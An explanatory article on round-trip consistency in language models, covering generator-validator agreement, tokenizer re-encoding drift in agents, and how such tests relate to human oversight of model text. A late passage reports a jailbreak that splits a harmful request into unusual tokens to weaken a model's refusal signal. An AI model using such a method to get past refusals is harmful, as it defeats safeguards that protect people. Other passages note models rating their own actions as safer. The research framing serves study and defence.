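# Round-trip consistency between what AI models generate and what they understand

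## What is a round trip through a model, and what can it show?

A round trip is a test that feeds an AI model's output back into a model and compares the result with the original input or with what the output appears to mean. A familiar example is translating English into French and then back into English. The same test works for a program and its description, a picture and its caption, or a sum and a judgment of whether the answer is correct.

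The method takes little work, because the starting point is also the correct answer. It also bears on how people supervise AI models, which they do largely by reading what the models write. That only works if a text affects a model in roughly the way its ordinary meaning would lead a person to expect. If a model used words in a way that worked on another model, or on itself a minute later, but that differed from what people take the words to mean, human readers would misunderstand the message. A round trip is an obvious way to look for such a private convention, but the result is easy to misread, because a trip can fail for mundane reasons and a perfect one can hide a private convention.

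### How a language model reads and writes

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each list using the tokens up to that position. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. The model uses the final activation at the last position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

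Software then draws one token according to those probabilities. This is sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The new token joins the end of the text and the model runs again on the longer text, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each round:

P(t₁ … tₘ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | prompt, t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

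The same prompt can produce different replies on different runs. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, and in an ordinary chat its earlier replies stay there, mistakes included. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With the old reply in its input, the model carried a setting over from the UMAP code and created a bug. It wrote correct code without the old reply.

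### What a text can mean to a model

Philosophers disagree about whether model output means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it does not, because words get their meaning partly from a speaker's intentions and language models have none of the right kind. Round-trip tests set this dispute aside by using a behavioural sense of "means", which is the effect a text has on what the model does after reading it. The tester then compares that effect with what people take the text to say.

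Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) formalize this idea in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*. For a model M and a text u, they define a function M_u that scores every possible continuation by how likely the model is to generate it after u. If M_u = M_v for two texts u and v, every continuation has the same score after either text, and in this sense the two texts have the same meaning for the model. Nobody can list all the continuations, but Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 samples from each text were enough to approximate the distance between two meanings. They did not simply prompt the model to judge similarity, because it may output that two sentences are similar without representing them alike internally.

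Most round trips use a cruder measure, the effect of a text on one task. A summary might help a model answer one question well but serve it badly for the next, so passing one task doesn't show that the text would work for others.

### Four designs

The simplest design has the model judge its own output. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7+8, but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. The model acts first as generator and then as validator. Generator-validator consistency is the share of cases in which its verdict agrees with what it was asked to write.

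In other tests, the model has to work back from its output to the original input. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a document and an editing instruction, then gives it the edited version with an instruction to undo the edit. A perfect model would return the original document, so nobody has to write a reference answer. A model can make a similar round trip with code by describing a program and then writing a program from the description.

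A model can also work from its own output instead of the original. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary by the model under test, then had that model answer the user's next message. Another model, GPT-5, compared these answers with answers based on the full transcript. The answers based on summaries were often as good or better.

The last design starts with an activation inside the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two copies of the company's model Claude, one that learns to turn an activation into English and another that learns to rebuild the activation from the English alone. The reconstruction score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. A good score does not guarantee that the text is true, and Anthropic reports explanations containing invented phrases that were absent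 from the model's input.

One formula covers most of this. Let F be the outward step, G the return step and d a measure of distance. The score for a starting point x is

d(x, G(F(x)))

and a perfect trip scores zero. Since both steps usually involve sampling, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, average over several outward outputs and their returns (they measure similarity, so for them higher is better). Inverting an edit and rebuilding an activation fit the formula as it stands. Judging fits if x is the goal, "write a correct answer" or "write a wrong one", and G is the verdict. When the model acts on its output, the comparison is between two actions, d(G(x), G(F(x))): what it does with the original and what it does with the substitute.

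*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses "self-consistency" to mean a majority vote over several sampled answers to the same question. That method is unrelated to round-trip consistency.

### What would chance score?

A round-trip score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model could score without understanding anything. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) ran one of the simplest possible round trips in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, and it illustrates this problem well. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave it the phrase and asked for the number. If 80 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 75, the error is 5. They drew 30 numbers and repeated each trip five times, for a total of 150 trips on each of 19 models.

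Suppose a model answers "equally likely" for every starting number between 0 and 100 and reads that phrase back as 50. Its errors spread evenly between 0 and 50, for an average of 25, even though its answers carry no information about the starting number. The right baseline is therefore 25 rather than the 33.3 that random guessing would average. Four of the 19 models had an average error above 25.

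The average error also has a floor, because a model that only ever returns k different numbers cannot match every starting point. If those numbers sit in the middle of k equal slices of a 100-point scale, the average error is a quarter of a slice, or 25/k points.

| Model | Different numbers returned (k) | Floor (25/k) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
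| Gemma4 8B (Google) | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (OpenAI) | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

Petridis and colleagues treat all error above the floor as genuine inconsistency, which is a little harsh because English probability words are not evenly spaced. A model might use only "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and always read them as 0, 50 and 100. Even if it picked the nearest word every time, and so was fully consistent, its average error would be 12.5, above the floor of 8.3. But vocabulary cannot explain an error of 20 in a model that returns 20 different numbers.

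The bottom two rows look similar, but only GPT-5.4 nano's answers clearly depended on the starting number. Petridis and colleagues shuffled the pairing of starting and returned numbers 5,000 times for each model to see how often random pairings would do as well as the real ones. For Mistral-7B, they did as well about 10% of the time, so its answers may have had nothing to do with the starting number. For GPT-5.4 nano, they did as well less than 0.01% of the time. GPT-5.4 nano was responding to the number, but so inaccurately that giving the same answer every time would have scored better.

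Other designs need their own baselines. When a model judges its own answers, it can score perfectly by always saying "correct". Li and colleagues prevented this in some of their tasks by asking the generator for a wrong answer as well as a right one, so a validator that ignores the answers' content would score 50%. Allamanis and colleagues replace the model's description of a piece of code with an empty phrase such as "TODO: Implement." and count how often the return step succeeds anyway. They credit the description only with the improvement over that figure, which they call the forward lift. In Huang and colleagues' study, 36.4% of the users' messages could be answered without the earlier conversation, so good replies to them are no evidence that the summary preserved anything. Deleting the whole history did make replies substantially worse, so some of the history helped with the remaining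 messages.

### Why the return step needs a fresh context

A fresh context is a new conversation in which the model sees its earlier output but not the request that produced it. The most obvious reason to use one is to prevent copying. If the number 80 is still in the conversation when the model has to turn "likely" back into a number, the model can copy it, and the test won't show how the model interprets the word.

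A model also treats a text differently when the text appears in its own turn of a conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in their own turn than when the user presents it in a new conversation. Telling the model that it was the author had very little effect. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors, some as crude as 1+1=3, in the user's message and in the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's text, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

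A subtler leak can occur within one conversation, where the model can draw on activations from before its reply as well as on the reply's words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers forced the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply. When asked about it in the next turn, Claude called the word an accident. When the researchers also inserted an activation pattern for "bread" at a point before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. This ability is unreliable, but a model judging its own text in the same conversation may be drawing on earlier activations related to what it was about to write. A tester who wants to know what the text itself conveys has to remove the model's access to those activations.

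A fresh context can leave out information the second task needs. A reply such as "yes, the second one" is clear only in its original conversation, so a model that fails to interpret it in a new one has not shown an inconsistency. Testers have to restate whatever the second task needs, as Li and colleagues do when they repeat the question in the validator's prompt.

### Where a mismatch comes from

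Even with the right baseline and a fresh context, a trip can fail at either the outward step or the return step. Suppose the outward step is right 90% of the time and the return step 80%. If the errors are independent and never cancel, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of trips succeed. Of 100 trips, 10 go wrong on the way out and another 18 on the way back, but the tester sees only the total of 28 failures. That total would be the same if the two rates were swapped, or if the outward step were always right and the return step were right 72% of the time.

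Independence is a strong assumption when one model does both jobs. If every input the model fails on the way out would also fail on the way back, the round-trip success rate rises to 80%. If no input would fail in both directions, the rate falls to 70%.

Errors can also cancel out. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, put "tit for tat" through a free online translator, which produced meaningless Portuguese and then returned a perfect "tit for tat". The opposite happened with a sentence about a home page, whose Italian translation was quite acceptable but came back into English as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". To tell these cases apart, someone has to check the intermediate translation, which brings back some of the human labour the method was meant to save.

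Random variation in sampling also causes mismatches. In the test by Petridis and colleagues, each model was given the same number five times. GPT-5.4 almost always chose the same word, while Gemma4 8B used about three different words. A single failed trip may be due to chance, so testers repeat trips before drawing conclusions.

The formula is of little help with the remaining case, the private convention. If a model writes a word in an odd sense and reads it back in the same odd sense, x returns intact and the distance is zero. The mismatch appears only when the return step is taken by a person or by a model that does not share the convention. The word "possible" is a mild example, since people disagree among themselves about it more than about almost any other probability word. The models in the study by Petridis and colleagues read it as about 51% on average, while people in older studies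 put it at about 37%. If a model writes "possible" for 50% and reads it back as 50%, the distance is zero, but a typical human reader would recover a number 13 points too low. Sending the text back to the same model any number of times will not measure this gap, which lies between x and what a person recovers from F(x).

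## Does a model read back the same tokens it wrote?

The return step of a round trip often starts from different tokens than the outward step produced. A model writes tokens, software joins them into text, and when the text goes back to a model, software splits it into tokens again. The new tokens can differ from the old ones even if every character is the same, so a person comparing the two texts would see no difference.

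### One word, several token sequences

The software that splits text is called a tokenizer. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. Take a toy tokenizer with four merges, in order of priority:

1. l + o → lo
2. H + e → He
3. He + l → Hel
4. Hel + lo → Hello

The tokenizer first splits the word "Hello" into H, e, l, l, o. It then merges l and o into lo, H and e into He, He and l into Hel, and finally Hel and lo into the single token Hello. It gives this result every time, and researchers call it the canonical split.

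The shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary, though. Seven sequences of these tokens spell "Hello", from the single token to five separate letters. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Models learn mostly from canonical splits, but they can write others. Suppose a model gives "Hello" a probability of 20% and "Hel" a probability of 0.1%, and "lo" follows "Hel" half the time. The model will write the word as two tokens 0.05% of the time, or about once in every 400 times it writes "Hello". In a similar example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a guide to training AI agents, "Hel" is token 3, "lo" is token 7 and "Hello" is token 4, so a model that wrote 3, 7 would read back 4.

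### How often the tokens change

In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) had three models each generate 1,000 texts at each of five lengths, then decoded and re-encoded the texts. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B in English and Qwen2.5 7B in Chinese.

| Tokens per text | Llama 2: tokens affected | Llama 2: texts affected | Qwen2.5: tokens affected | Qwen2.5: texts affected |
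|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.176% | 3.9% | 0.558% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.215% | 17.7% | 0.349% | 18.1% |
| 200 | 0.228% | 33.6% | 0.400% | 39.4% |
| 400 | 0.223% | 53.0% | 0.467% | 66.4% |

The rate per token hardly depends on length, but one changed token is enough to make a text count as changed. If each token had an independent chance p of changing, a text of n tokens would change with probability

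1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Llama 2 at 200 tokens, this gives 1 − 0.99772²⁰⁰, or about 37%, close to the observed 33.6%. For Qwen2.5 it gives 55%, well above the observed 39.4%. The formula overestimates because the affected tokens come in groups. When a model writes "nobody" as "no" and "body", for example, a single split affects two tokens.

Some of Llama 2's mismatches arose because the model wrote the reserved markers for the start and end of a text, which were lost in re-encoding under the tokenizer's default settings.

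Dong and Qin (2026) found much lower rates in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*. They sampled 2,048 answers per model from four models in each of three settings, using addition problems and school word problems. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, had mismatches in up to 5.2% of its answers. No other model exceeded 0.4%, and at most 0.08% of tokens differed in any setting. These were short answers from models trained to follow instructions, whereas Yan and Murawaki had base models continue ordinary web text. Dong and Qin's sampler also dropped the least likely tokens, which probably include most of the odd splits.

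They counted 274 places where the tokens differed. Re-encoding merged tokens in 201 of them, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in only 8. In these places, the model therefore reads back a more conventional tokenization of what it wrote, usually with fewer tokens.

### Larger changes in agent systems

An agent works on a task over many turns, calling tools such as a file reader or a terminal. The software around the model, called a harness, extracts each tool call from the model's output, runs it and adds the result to the conversation. Many harnesses store the conversation as structured data and rebuild the whole prompt from it at every turn, which can change the text itself.

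In LMSYS's example, a model writes a tool call in JSON, a common data format, with no spaces after the colons and commas. The harness parses the call, and the software that rebuilds the prompt writes it again with spaces. The call means the same thing but has different tokens. vLLM's blog post *No More Retokenization Drift*, by the team behind the agent-training software Agent Lightning, adds that some parsers silently repair invalid JSON, so the model reads a correct call where it had written a faulty one.

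Whole passages can also disappear from what the model reads back. The standard prompt formats for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop any reasoning the model wrote before the latest user message. Some harnesses insert terminal output as a user message, which makes these formats drop the model's reasoning in the middle of a task.

The mismatch can also affect control tokens, which are reserved for marking where a message or a tool call begins. Each control token has its own number and prints as a short string of characters. If those characters arrive as ordinary text, the tokenizer may encode them as several ordinary tokens, which don't serve this function. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) traced a large loss of performance to such a mix-up. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fixed 42% of the software bugs in a standard benchmark, compared with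 the 62% OpenAI had reported.

In one run, the model tried to open a file, but a stray control token, which normally marks what kind of message follows, ended up next to the tool's name. The server took the token as part of the name, and the harness rejected the call because no such tool existed. On the next turn, the model treated the failure as its own mistake, retried in the wrong format and then ran a search without having read the file. Once such a call was in the conversation, the server kept re-encoding the control token as ordinary text.

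Gupta and colleagues noticed the problem through the server's cache, which saves work when a new prompt begins with text the server has already processed. The cache suddenly stopped matching, which meant the conversation had changed by the time it came back to the server. After they corrected the server and had the harness retry broken calls before those calls entered the conversation, the score rose to 64.64%.

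Dong and Qin found the opposite mix-up in three answers from a Llama model. The model had spelled out a control token in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding turned that text into the real control token.

### Passing token numbers instead of text

The remedy is to keep the IDs of the tokens the model wrote and feed them back unchanged. Engineers call this token-in, token-out. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The harness still decodes the output to determine which tool to run, but then discards the decoded text. It tokenizes only new material, such as the tool's result.

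Developers began passing token numbers instead of text mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. If the training software re-encodes the text, it may adjust the probability of tokens the model never wrote. *AT²PO* (2026) attributes unstable training of a Qwen3 4B agent primarily to this mismatch, and switched to passing token numbers.

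Dong and Qin's measurements suggest that odd splits alone may not do much harm. They deliberately split about one token in 25 in a model's addition answers and computed a training step from the result. This changed the step about 56% as much as using a different batch of answers would have. That is a large effect, but real re-encoding changed at most one token in 1,250. They also trained a model 18 times on the tokens as sampled and 18 times with a tenth of them split. Training on the tokens as sampled did better in 14 of the 18 pairs, by 1.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. The more serious trouble in agent training may therefore come from rebuilt tool calls and deleted reasoning, which Dong and Qin did not test in training.

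Token passing requires a server that accepts and returns token numbers, and many commercial services exchange only text. It also cannot preserve a history that the agent deliberately rewrites, for example by replacing dozens of turns with a summary. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model trained on its exact tokens may later run in a product that formats the conversation slightly differently, and that a missing newline can noticeably degrade its performance. During training, Laguna's developers therefore rebuild the conversation each time the model finishes a piece of output and check that the text matches.

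A text log does not show how the model split its words into tokens, so a model that reads its own token numbers receives information that a person reading the log lacks. Re-encoding the text erases that information. Whether this could matter for oversight depends on how much a model's behaviour changes with the split.

### Does the split matter to the model?

Researchers test this by giving a model the same prompt split into tokens in different ways. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) provides the baseline for the 2026 experiments. It compares the canonical split with random splits and with one token per character. Its benchmarks include ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

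| Model and benchmark | Canonical | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 86.4% | 84.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 76.2% | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 77.0% | 39.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% |

Qwen2.5 could read text split into single letters almost as well as normal text, while OLMo 2 performed close to chance on it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) shows that how well models handle unusual tokenization also depends on the language.

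In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested whether re-splitting a prompt into different tokens changes individual answers. They re-split each prompt 150 times, from lightly to completely, and had OLMo 2 7B always choose its most likely next token, so that any difference in the answer came from the split. For comparison, they sampled the same number of answers to the prompt with its canonical split. The canonical split did better on average, with the largest gap on programming problems, but the model solved some of those problems only when the prompt was re-split. A few such cases could be luck, because the model had many attempts at each problem.

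On the same programming problems, re-splitting the text into different tokens hurt more than typing errors did, even though only the typing errors change the visible text. The comparison is rough because Jain and colleagues put typing errors only in the written description, not in the surrounding code. They also compared the activations at the end of prompts that were split differently. During training, the differences shrank in most layers but did not disappear, and they grew in the last layer.

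In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tried all 526 possible single splits in twenty sentences and measured the probability OLMo 2 7B then assigned to a given continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, while 39.2% of splits made it more likely. The largest drop was to about 1/56 of the original probability. As they added splits, the continuation became less likely in every sentence, but the rate of decline depended more on the sentence than on which tokens they split.

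Across these experiments, models understand most re-split text, usually do somewhat worse on it and occasionally do better. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Jain and colleagues' main experiments and Wolf and colleagues' test of single splits both used OLMo 2, the most sensitive of the three models in *Broken Tokens?*. All these experiments move text away from the canonical split, whereas ordinary re-encoding moves it back. A model that rereads its own words as text is therefore more likely to get an easier version than a harder one, so re-encoding alone is a poor explanation for a large drop in a round-trip score.

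Refusals are a more worrying exception. Earlier researchers had found that an attacker can make a model comply with a harmful request by searching for an unusual way to split it into tokens. The text still looks normal to a person, unlike the garbled strings that some models can read. Wolf and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to see what these attacks changed. The attacks reduced the accuracy of a classifier for the request's topic no more than random re-splitting did, but they also made a classifier for whether the model should refuse less accurate. The activations still represented the topic, but the signal that normally leads to a refusal was weaker.

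They then trained models to respond to re-split prompts as they would to the canonical version. When the training included harmful requests, this made the attack less successful but somewhat reduced benchmark accuracy. With harmless prompts alone, the attack's success rate on OLMo 2 fell only from 40% to 31.5%, even though the activations for re-split harmful requests had moved most of the way towards those for the canonical versions. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that training on random splits also makes models more accurate on re-split questions, but it doesn't measure refusals.

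## Does a language model agree with its own answers?

ChatGPT wrote "15" for 7+8 and then rejected 7+8=15. Re-encoding can't explain this contradiction, because it changes few of the tokens a model reads back, and here the text came back intact. The same model gave conflicting results when generating the answer and when checking it. Later work on this problem builds on the test that Li and colleagues designed.

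### Scoring agreement

The generator query, such as "What is 7+8?", asks for a free-text answer, and the validator query puts that answer into a question with two possible replies, such as "7+8=15, True or False?". Li and colleagues add a random choice to one of the two queries so that a validator can't get a perfect score by always approving.

One fix is to toss a coin and ask the generator for either a right answer or a wrong one. Let r be 1 if the request is for a right answer and −1 if it is for a wrong one. The generator writes g(x, r) in response to question x, and the validator's verdict v is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The case is consistent if

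r = v(x, g(x, r))

and the score is the share of consistent cases. For 7+8, suppose the coin asks for a right answer and the model writes 15. Then r is 1, ChatGPT's "False" makes v equal to −1, and the case is inconsistent. If the coin asks for a wrong answer and the model writes 16, "False" is the consistent verdict.

The other fix gives the validator two options, labelled A and B, in random order, so always choosing A scores 50%. For example, after the model rewrites a sentence to be funnier, the validator has to pick the funnier of the original and the rewrite.

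Neither fix makes the score a measure of accuracy, because the score falls when the validator catches a real mistake. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model has to change one number in 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 to make the total 52. It proposes 4×7 + 3×11 = 52, and the validator correctly replies "False", since the sum is 61 (changing the 4 to a 1 would have worked). If the model was asked for a correct answer, the test still counts this as an inconsistency.

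### Results from 2023

Li and colleagues tested four models in June 2023. The arithmetic task used numbers of up to five digits, and the number puzzles were like the one above. In the persona task, the model had to stay in character even when the assignment conflicted with the character's beliefs. For example, it had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as a gun-control advocate.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
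|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7% | 75.6% | 84.4% | 53.9% |
| Number puzzles | 66.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 50.2% |
| Persona | 79.6% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 49.0% |
| Trivia | 89.6% | 95.3% | 86.9% | 79.9% |
| Rewriting in a style | 92.6% | 94.3% | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6% |
| Average | 79.1% | 75.8% | 77.0% | 59.9% |

The averages for the three OpenAI models leave out harmful questions, because those models gave the same stock reply whatever the request. Alpaca-30B, an open model, was close to the 50% chance level on four of its six tasks. GPT-4 scored below the older GPT-3.5 only because of the persona task. Without that task, GPT-4 would lead 81.8% to 79.0%.

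### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also proposed consistency fine-tuning, which doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. The model answers a batch of questions and then judges its own answers. A program discards every pair in which the answer and the judgment disagree, and training makes the remaining answers and judgments more likely. The improved model then produces a new batch.

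The paper's abstract gives the improvement for Alpaca-30B as 60% to 93%. The 60% comes from the table above. In the training experiment, the model reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks and started at 65.1%. It reached 85.9%, 93.0% and 94.1% over three rounds. Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, left it at 63.4%. The improvement also carried over to writing styles and question types absent from the training.

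Agreement is a useful filter when the generator and validator make different mistakes. On trivia, answers the validator agreed with were correct 10 percentage points more often than the rest. But the two can also make the same mistake. A model that wrote 16 for 7+8 and confirmed it every time would be perfectly consistent, so the wrong answer would pass the filter and training would reinforce it.

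Li and colleagues report that accuracy rose by an average of 14 points for the generator and 6.5 for the validator. Most of the gain came in the first round. On number puzzles, the generator's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5% in the third round, while consistency stayed at 97%.

On tasks without a fixed right answer, consistency can also rise without the output getting better. Over the three rounds, consistency on style rewriting rose from 75.9% to 93.9%, but GPT-4's score for the rewrites hardly changed (from 0.892 to 0.884). The model may have become better at recognising its own idea of "humorous". Nothing in the method ties that idea to what people find funny, so consistency fine-tuning could in principle teach the model a meaning of the word that people don't share. Li and colleagues did not test for this, and they used GPT-4 instead of people to rate the rewrites.

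### Comparing every candidate answer

This test covers only answers the model writes, whereas a model acting as a judge also has to assess answers it would rarely write. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared generating and judging across a set of candidate answers. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, gave "fruit" as the most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It made the opposite error with poodles. It answered that a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" was such an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of" that the pair ranked 554th among the test examples.

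For each candidate answer, they computed two scores. The validator's score is log(P(yes) / P(no)). The generator's score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token. They then measured the correlation between the two, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

On questions about categories, Gemma-2-2B's scores in the two roles had a correlation of 0.76. Much of this came from the model scoring right answers above wrong ones in both roles. The correlation was 0.55 among the right answers alone and 0.45 among the wrong ones. On trivia, where all the candidates were right answers, it was only 0.19.

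The RankAlign paper also introduces a training method of the same name. The method takes two question-and-answer pairs and checks which answer the generator assigns a higher probability. It then trains the validator to give that pair a higher probability of "Yes" than the other. This raised the correlation between generator and validator by 0.32 on average, far more than consistency fine-tuning did.

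The method trains the validator to agree with the generator whether or not the generator is right. On trivia, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers its validator accepted fell from 64% to 40%. Its generator also got worse, as the share of correct answers that began with one of its 100 most likely tokens fell from 89% to 45%. The two Llama models in the study kept most of their generator accuracy on the same task.

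### Why the raw scores should differ

A year later, much of the same team concluded in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that the raw scores were the wrong target. Their example is naming a noble gas, which has seven correct answers. A good validator should give each of them a probability of nearly 100%. The generator's probabilities have to add up to 100%, so even an equal division would leave each gas with about 14%. In practice, it will name helium far more often than oganesson. Wording also affects the generator's probabilities, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct but the first is much more common.

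Their correction asks the model for a wrong answer as well. Let V be the probability the model gives to an answer being correct. Let a be how often it picks that answer when it believes the answer is correct and wants a right one, and b how often it picks it when it believes the answer is incorrect and wants a wrong one. A perfectly coherent model would write the answer with probability R when asked for a right answer and W when asked for a wrong one:

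R = V × a

W = (1 − V) × b

Dividing gives

R / W = V / (1 − V) × a / b

If a word is equally common in both situations, a and b cancel and the ratio R / W equals the validator's odds.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that helium is a noble gas and 90% sure that oganesson is, but picks helium 40% of the time and oganesson 1% of the time. When asked for a noble gas, it writes "helium" with probability 36% and "oganesson" with probability 0.9%, a fortyfold difference despite equal confidence. When asked for something that isn't a noble gas, it writes "helium" with probability 4% and "oganesson" with probability 0.1%. For each element, the first probability is nine times the second, which matches the model's 90-to-10 odds that the element is a noble gas.

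Real models aren't coherent in this way, and nobody can observe a and b directly to check that they cancel. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried a correction that takes less computation, which divides by the probability of the answer without the question. The table shows the correlation between generator and validator before any training. The programming task used Gemma-4-31b, and the other two used Gemma-2-9b.

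| Generator score | Following instructions | Programming | Naming members of a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.163 | 0.341 | 0.315 |
| Corrected with a wrong-answer request | 0.253 | 0.385 | 0.480 |
| Corrected with no question | 0.440 | 0.224 | 0.500 |

Part of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from comparing two different quantities. But much of the inconsistency remains after correction, and the method that needs less compute made the correlation worse on programming.

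Their training method, FLORA, reverses the direction of RankAlign by training the generator's corrected score to follow the validator's ranking of pairs of answers. FLORA also learns from some answers with known labels and drops pairs in which the validator's order contradicts a label, so errors that both roles share are less likely to spread. On programming, Gemma-4-31b's correlation rose to 0.76, and the chance that a correct program outscored an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%. The validator's accuracy also rose.

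Some of this would have happened without the correction, since FLORA still reached a correlation of 0.60 when the training used uncorrected scores. With Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary fine-tuning on labelled programs produced better program rankings than FLORA did (94% against 89%). All these figures are for fixed sets of candidates, and the paper doesn't show that the answer a user would receive gets better.

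### Measurements on newer models

No published generator-validator test appears to cover GPT-6 or Claude Fable, the strongest models of late 2026. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports the closest recent measurement, covering ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Other researchers have used the same write-then-judge design to test whether models can apply concepts they define, and whether they stand by their own counterfactual explanations.

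In ten of the twelve tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig, a model can get full marks by always saying "yes", a problem that Li and colleagues avoided. In one test, for example, the model has to write a correct answer with a faulty explanation and then say whether the text has both. The consistent reply is "yes", as it is in the other nine. Mancoridis and Hitzig adjust the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, but this doesn't remove the problem, which they list among their limitations. On the faulty-explanation test, the older GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. GPT-4o may have been better at recognising its own bad reasoning, or just more inclined to say "yes". GPT-5 may also have written explanations that weren't faulty.

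The other two tests are more informative because the model has to solve a question it has edited. In one, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that every original option is wrong and adds "None of the above". GPT-5.2 then chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 about 45% (scores converted back to plain percentages), compared with 20% for guessing among five options. In the other test, the model edits the question to make a different existing option correct. Both models chose the intended option about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The samples were small, with standard errors of 12 to 17 points. A wrong answer could come from a bad edit or a bad solution, but the scores only include multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

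Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared models' consistency scores with how often they repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher scores repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for medical knowledge. The comparison covered ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. A habit of saying "yes" would raise most of the consistency scores, so the study may have found that models that tend to say "yes" make more medical mistakes, which is less surprising than a general conflict between consistency and reliability.

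### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

A more ordinary explanation for many disagreements is that models learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm the right cure before they could name it. Later training on unrelated facts also damaged recall more than recognition.

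When the training text switched to a new cure, the models began naming the new one but still answered yes when asked about either. A yes-or-no test on the model's own answer would record perfect agreement and miss the contradiction. Making the model choose between the two cures would at least show which one it favors.

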